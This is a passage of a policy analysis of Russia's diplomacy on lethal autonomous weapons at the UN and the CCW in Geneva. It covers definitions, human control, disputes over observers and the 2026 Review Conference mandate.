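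Russia's definition is consistent if "involvement" means helping to carry out the mission, which is the most charitable reading. A weapon could search, choose and attack by itself while a person watched, ready to intervene, just as a driverless train runs by itself even though someone in a control room can stop it. Still, "without the need for" an operator would have been clearer than "without any involvement".

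However, this reading widens the definition. The air-defence gun in the table would count as a LAWS if it can complete its task without help, although Russia did not want existing highly automated systems put in a special category for immediate restrictions. If watching does count as involvement, a weapon with the monitoring that Russia recommends would not be a LAWS. Russia would need to say which reading it means before other states could use its definition in a treaty.

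An off switch also depends on the operator's radio link, which an enemy may jam. The Red Cross would therefore require weapons to destroy or deactivate themselves if users cannot supervise them and switch them off. And because Russia would allow a "higher-level control system" to intervene instead of a person, its version of the off switch does not guarantee that a human can stop an attack.

### What did Russia mean by human control?

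Neither explanation of vote dealt with human control. In the submission Russia called it an important constraint on LAWS, but said that each state should choose the form and need not use direct control. It listed eight means:

- making the weapon more reliable and tolerant of faults
- limiting the types of target
- limiting how long, where and on what scale it operates
- intervening in time and deactivating it
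- testing it in realistic operating conditions
- letting only people who have mastered the procedures operate it
- checking the production of its parts and of the whole weapon
- checking the sorting and disposal of its parts and of the whole weapon

The ability to intervene and the limits on targets, time and place are close to what the Red Cross wants. The checks on production and disposal are also useful, but they don't give anyone control over a particular attack, and even a well-made weapon can select the wrong target.

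Russia rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" because it believed the phrase had no general relation to law and only politicised the discussion. PIR Center adds that deciding how much control is "meaningful" would be an arbitrary value judgement, which governments could use to pursue their own interests. The term is vague. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide*, written for a UN simulation, notes that the term has no agreed definition, but suggests that the people in control should understand the system, be able to override it and make conscious decisions about targets.

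The vagueness of "meaningful human control" is alone a weak reason to keep it out of the law of war. Commanders already have to make a value judgement about whether civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage they expect. Dropping the phrase would not settle the disagreement, because the Red Cross's proposed definition, bans and limits do not use it. Russia and the Red Cross both name limits on targets, duration and area as ways to control these weapons, but the Red Cross wants a treaty to require them, while Russia wants each government to decide whether and how to apply them.

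## Did Russia's conduct in Geneva match what it said in New York?

In New York, Russia said that the group of experts worked well, that outsiders could already take part in its meetings, and that it should continue under its existing terms. Russia's record in Geneva only partly supports this. It accepted the group's mandates and joined the consensus on its final report, but it also delayed several CCW meetings over procedure, mostly over what observers could do.

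### Procedural disputes before 2026

One dispute took place in the group of experts, probably in March 2022. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that Russia resisted the opening of the session, alleged discriminatory barriers to its own participation, and then blocked basic procedural decisions. After two days the Brazilian chair, Flávio Soares Damico, switched to an informal format so that delegates could talk. That ended the recording and live streaming, and Russia blocked a request to keep the stream going. If the date is right, Russia's complaint may have had some substance, because European countries had just closed their airspace to Russian aircraft after the invasion of Ukraine, but travel problems don't explain why Russia blocked the live stream.

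The contrast with New York was sharper in November 2023. Two weeks after Belousov praised the group in the First Committee, CCW members gathered for their annual meeting, where they set the group's mandate. Russia objected to the participation of observers, and members ended up holding the whole meeting informally and negotiating the outcome behind closed doors. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* calls this unprecedented.

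Russia accepted the new mandate at that meeting. Under the mandate, as the United Nations (2025) later restated it, the experts were to "consider and formulate, by consensus," the elements of an instrument. They had until the 2026 Review Conference, though members encouraged them to finish before the end of 2025. Reaching Critical Will called the wording "heavily caveated" and thought only a mandate to negotiate a treaty would be real progress. Russia had just told the First Committee that it opposed any such treaty, so accepting the weaker mandate was consistent with its position.

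Russia raised the issue of observers again at the annual meeting of 13 to 15 November 2024, about a week after its delegate had told the First Committee that the Geneva talks were already open. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if members restricted observers' participation. Members again met informally. Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) says the meeting ended "without notable progress".

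Russia's position on the substance barely changed in these years. According to the legal news site Jurist, Russia argued in a 2024 working paper for the experts (CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.2) that their discussions must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework. Belousov had said much the same in 2023.

The disputes harmed the forum that Russia wanted to protect. In October 2025, Vorontsov assured the First Committee of Russia's "unwavering commitment" to the CCW and called on members to strengthen it. At the CCW's own annual meeting that year, the Eastern European states gave up their right to nominate a president for the Review Conference. Reaching Critical Will (2025) was not surprised that few delegations wanted the job, given how often states had used procedural arguments to prevent debate. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni eventually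 took it.

### The experts' report of September 2026

The group completed its mandate on 4 September 2026, when it adopted a report by consensus that set out the elements of an instrument. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls this a "significant diplomatic breakthrough". The report, which Russia could have blocked, is the best evidence for Russia's claim that the group could produce results.

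In the report, the experts describe a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that, without an operator intervening, can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The reference to loss of life was a success for Russia and a few other states. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the 2025 talks, while most states wanted to delete it.

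Russia seems to have compromised too. The definition it sent to the Secretary-General in 2024 excluded munitions, but the experts' description does not, so it would appear to cover a loitering munition that selects its own target and kills people.

Sari thinks the agreement conceals some disagreement. The chair's June draft covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, whereas the final text covers those "operating together" with one. Taken literally, the new wording could include a distant sensor that happens to supply targeting data, and governments might then have to review the sensor's legality as part of a weapon. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old.

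Treaty supporters were disappointed with the report. *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026) says the talks produced a definition but diluted the language on control. *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) says the text does not fully reflect the group's progress but is still a sufficient basis for negotiations. By then, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that supported using the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

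Russia and the United States both helped weaken the report. The treaty advocate Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it "heavily watered-down" and portrays the two governments as chipping away at the text. He does not say which words each removed, so it is hard to tell how much of the weakening was Russia's doing.

### The dispute over observers

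The Review Conference was due to open on Monday 16 November 2026. On the Thursday and Friday before it, CCW members held two smaller meetings, on explosive remnants of war and on mines and booby traps. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that Russia would not approve the agendas unless members limited when observer organisations could speak, and that both meetings ended without an agenda.

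Russia's main complaint was about the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. A Russian representative said on the Friday that the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer" in order to politicise the discussion. Russia set three conditions:

- Observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of the day.
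- They would speak "in a non-politicised manner".
- If any state party reported a breach, the whole segment would stop.

Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, said these conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members objected that one delegation could overrule the conference president. The United States also objected to the conditions, although it sided with Russia against a treaty, which suggests the dispute was not just between supporters and opponents of new rules.

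Russia then blocked the agenda at the opening of the Review Conference, Arete News reported. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in Global Issues' *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that members never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week. Rauf, who was giving a personal view, also said that many delegations saw the EU as disruptive and hypocritical because it spoke forcefully about Ukraine but was relatively silent about Gaza. On this account, some delegations shared Russia's irritation with the EU, though they did not necessarily support blocking the agenda.

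### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 midway through the conference, but according to Jurist, that count included states that were merely open to negotiating a binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and wanted to conclude a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. A more widely supported proposal gave negotiators until 2028.

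The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law already covered the weapons.

Løvold gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal. Much of it concerns closed meetings, and he wanted them to lead to a treaty.

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
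| Thursday evening | The same, but with the operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. "Consider and formulate" was an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then a partly binding instrument that would presumably become a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
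| About 2:00 on Saturday | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | To "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

"Consider and formulate" came from the 2023 mandate. If members had adopted that alternative, they would have asked the experts to keep doing roughly what they had just finished.

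The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Members instructed the group of experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the experts had drafted it and recommended which of the two to adopt.

According to Løvold, Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last hours. Rauf also attributes the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" to Russia. But the 2 a.m. text already left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Treaty supporters had conceded that point earlier in the night, when they were trying to win over the United States as well as Russia. Russia's final objections therefore weakened the mandate further, but were not the only reason it was weak.

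Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". That description is reasonable, because the experts now have to draft an instrument, whereas under the 2023 mandate they only had to formulate its elements. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat who attended the talks told Reuters that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility".

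Russia's refusal to accept "negotiate" in Geneva was consistent with its statements in New York. A year earlier it had objected to the third Austrian resolution because it referred to future negotiations. But Russia accepted slightly more in Geneva than it had in its 2024 submission, in which it called even discussions aimed at agreeing on rules of behaviour "premature".

### Was the Geneva format inclusive?

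Russia's attempts to restrict observers' access to the Geneva talks make its 2024 claim that those talks were already inclusive much less convincing. Russia should not be trying to restrict access that it cites as a reason not to hold talks elsewhere.

Russia's delegate was talking about the group of experts. The observer disputes of 2023, 2024 and 2026 took place in other CCW meetings, so they don't prove that the experts' sessions were closed. Brazil's delegate had confirmed in 2023 that observers were active in those sessions. But members decide in the other meetings what the experts may work on and for how long, so an organisation that can't speak there has only limited influence, even if it can speak to the experts.

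Russia's conditions in 2026 would also have been a poor way to deal with the EU, because all 27 EU members belong to the CCW and can condemn the war in Ukraine in their own names. The Red Cross and campaign groups have no such alternative, and under Russia's terms they could have lost their turn to speak because of something the EU said. Russia did not ask to expel observers, and a fixed slot at the end of the day would still have let them speak, but the power to stop the whole segment is harder to defend.

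### Does Russia only want a veto?

Critics say that Russia praises the CCW because nothing can happen there without its consent. Løvold argues that the new mandate lets either Russia or the United States veto any later move towards binding rules. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who writes more generally that CCW members have turned consensus from an aspiration into a requirement. She says this makes the system "vulnerable to strategic exploitation", because a government can gain disproportionate leverage by withholding its agreement.

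Russia's behaviour at the Review Conference fits this criticism well. It used the consensus practice on both procedure and substance, and gained something on substance as a result. The other members could not outvote it on either, though they could have in the General Assembly.

The criticism can go too far, because Russia never promised to accept a treaty in exchange for keeping the talks in Geneva. It said openly in 2023 that it opposed one, and in all three explanations of vote it favoured a forum in which it could refuse one. Most of what happened in November 2026 was predictable from those statements, but probably not that Russia would block the agenda of a forum to which it had declared its "unwavering commitment".

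Other countries also opposed binding rules. Reuters names the United States and Israel as opponents in 2026. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reports that the opponents of a ban at the previous Review Conference, in 2021, included Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Israel. The consensus practice was useful to all of them, and a government that expects Russia to object can keep quiet about its own objections.

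Russia's wish to keep its veto does not fully explain the fight over observers, because Russia could have let the EU speak, allowed the conference to open normally and still refused a treaty on the last night. Blocking the agenda took up time that treaty supporters needed, and that may have been one of Russia's aims. But Russia had also blocked the meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war, where members were reviewing existing protocols and no treaty on autonomous weapons was at stake. Anger at the EU over Ukraine is a more plausible reason for blocking those meetings.

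In a 2022 study, the political scientist Anna Nadibaidze linked Russia's position on autonomous weapons to its identity as a great power. On this view, Russia cares about its standing among other states as well as its military options. That could help explain why it values a forum where others need its agreement, and why it reacted so strongly to what it saw as discrimination in 2022 and later to the EU's criticism. This reading is plausible but hard to test, because a government that only wanted to protect its weapons programmes might have done many of the same things.

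The Russian delegation may also have lacked the authority to agree. Løvold heard from delegates that its head had reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates suspected that this claim was a bargaining tactic.

Whatever its motives, Russia may have made the parallel process it warned about in New York more likely. Shortly before the Review Conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged governments to prepare talks outside the CCW, modelled on those that produced the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Rauf expects the decision to take that route to depend on whether the experts achieve anything meaningful in 2027 and 2028 and, if they fail, on whether treaty supporters have the political will to leave.
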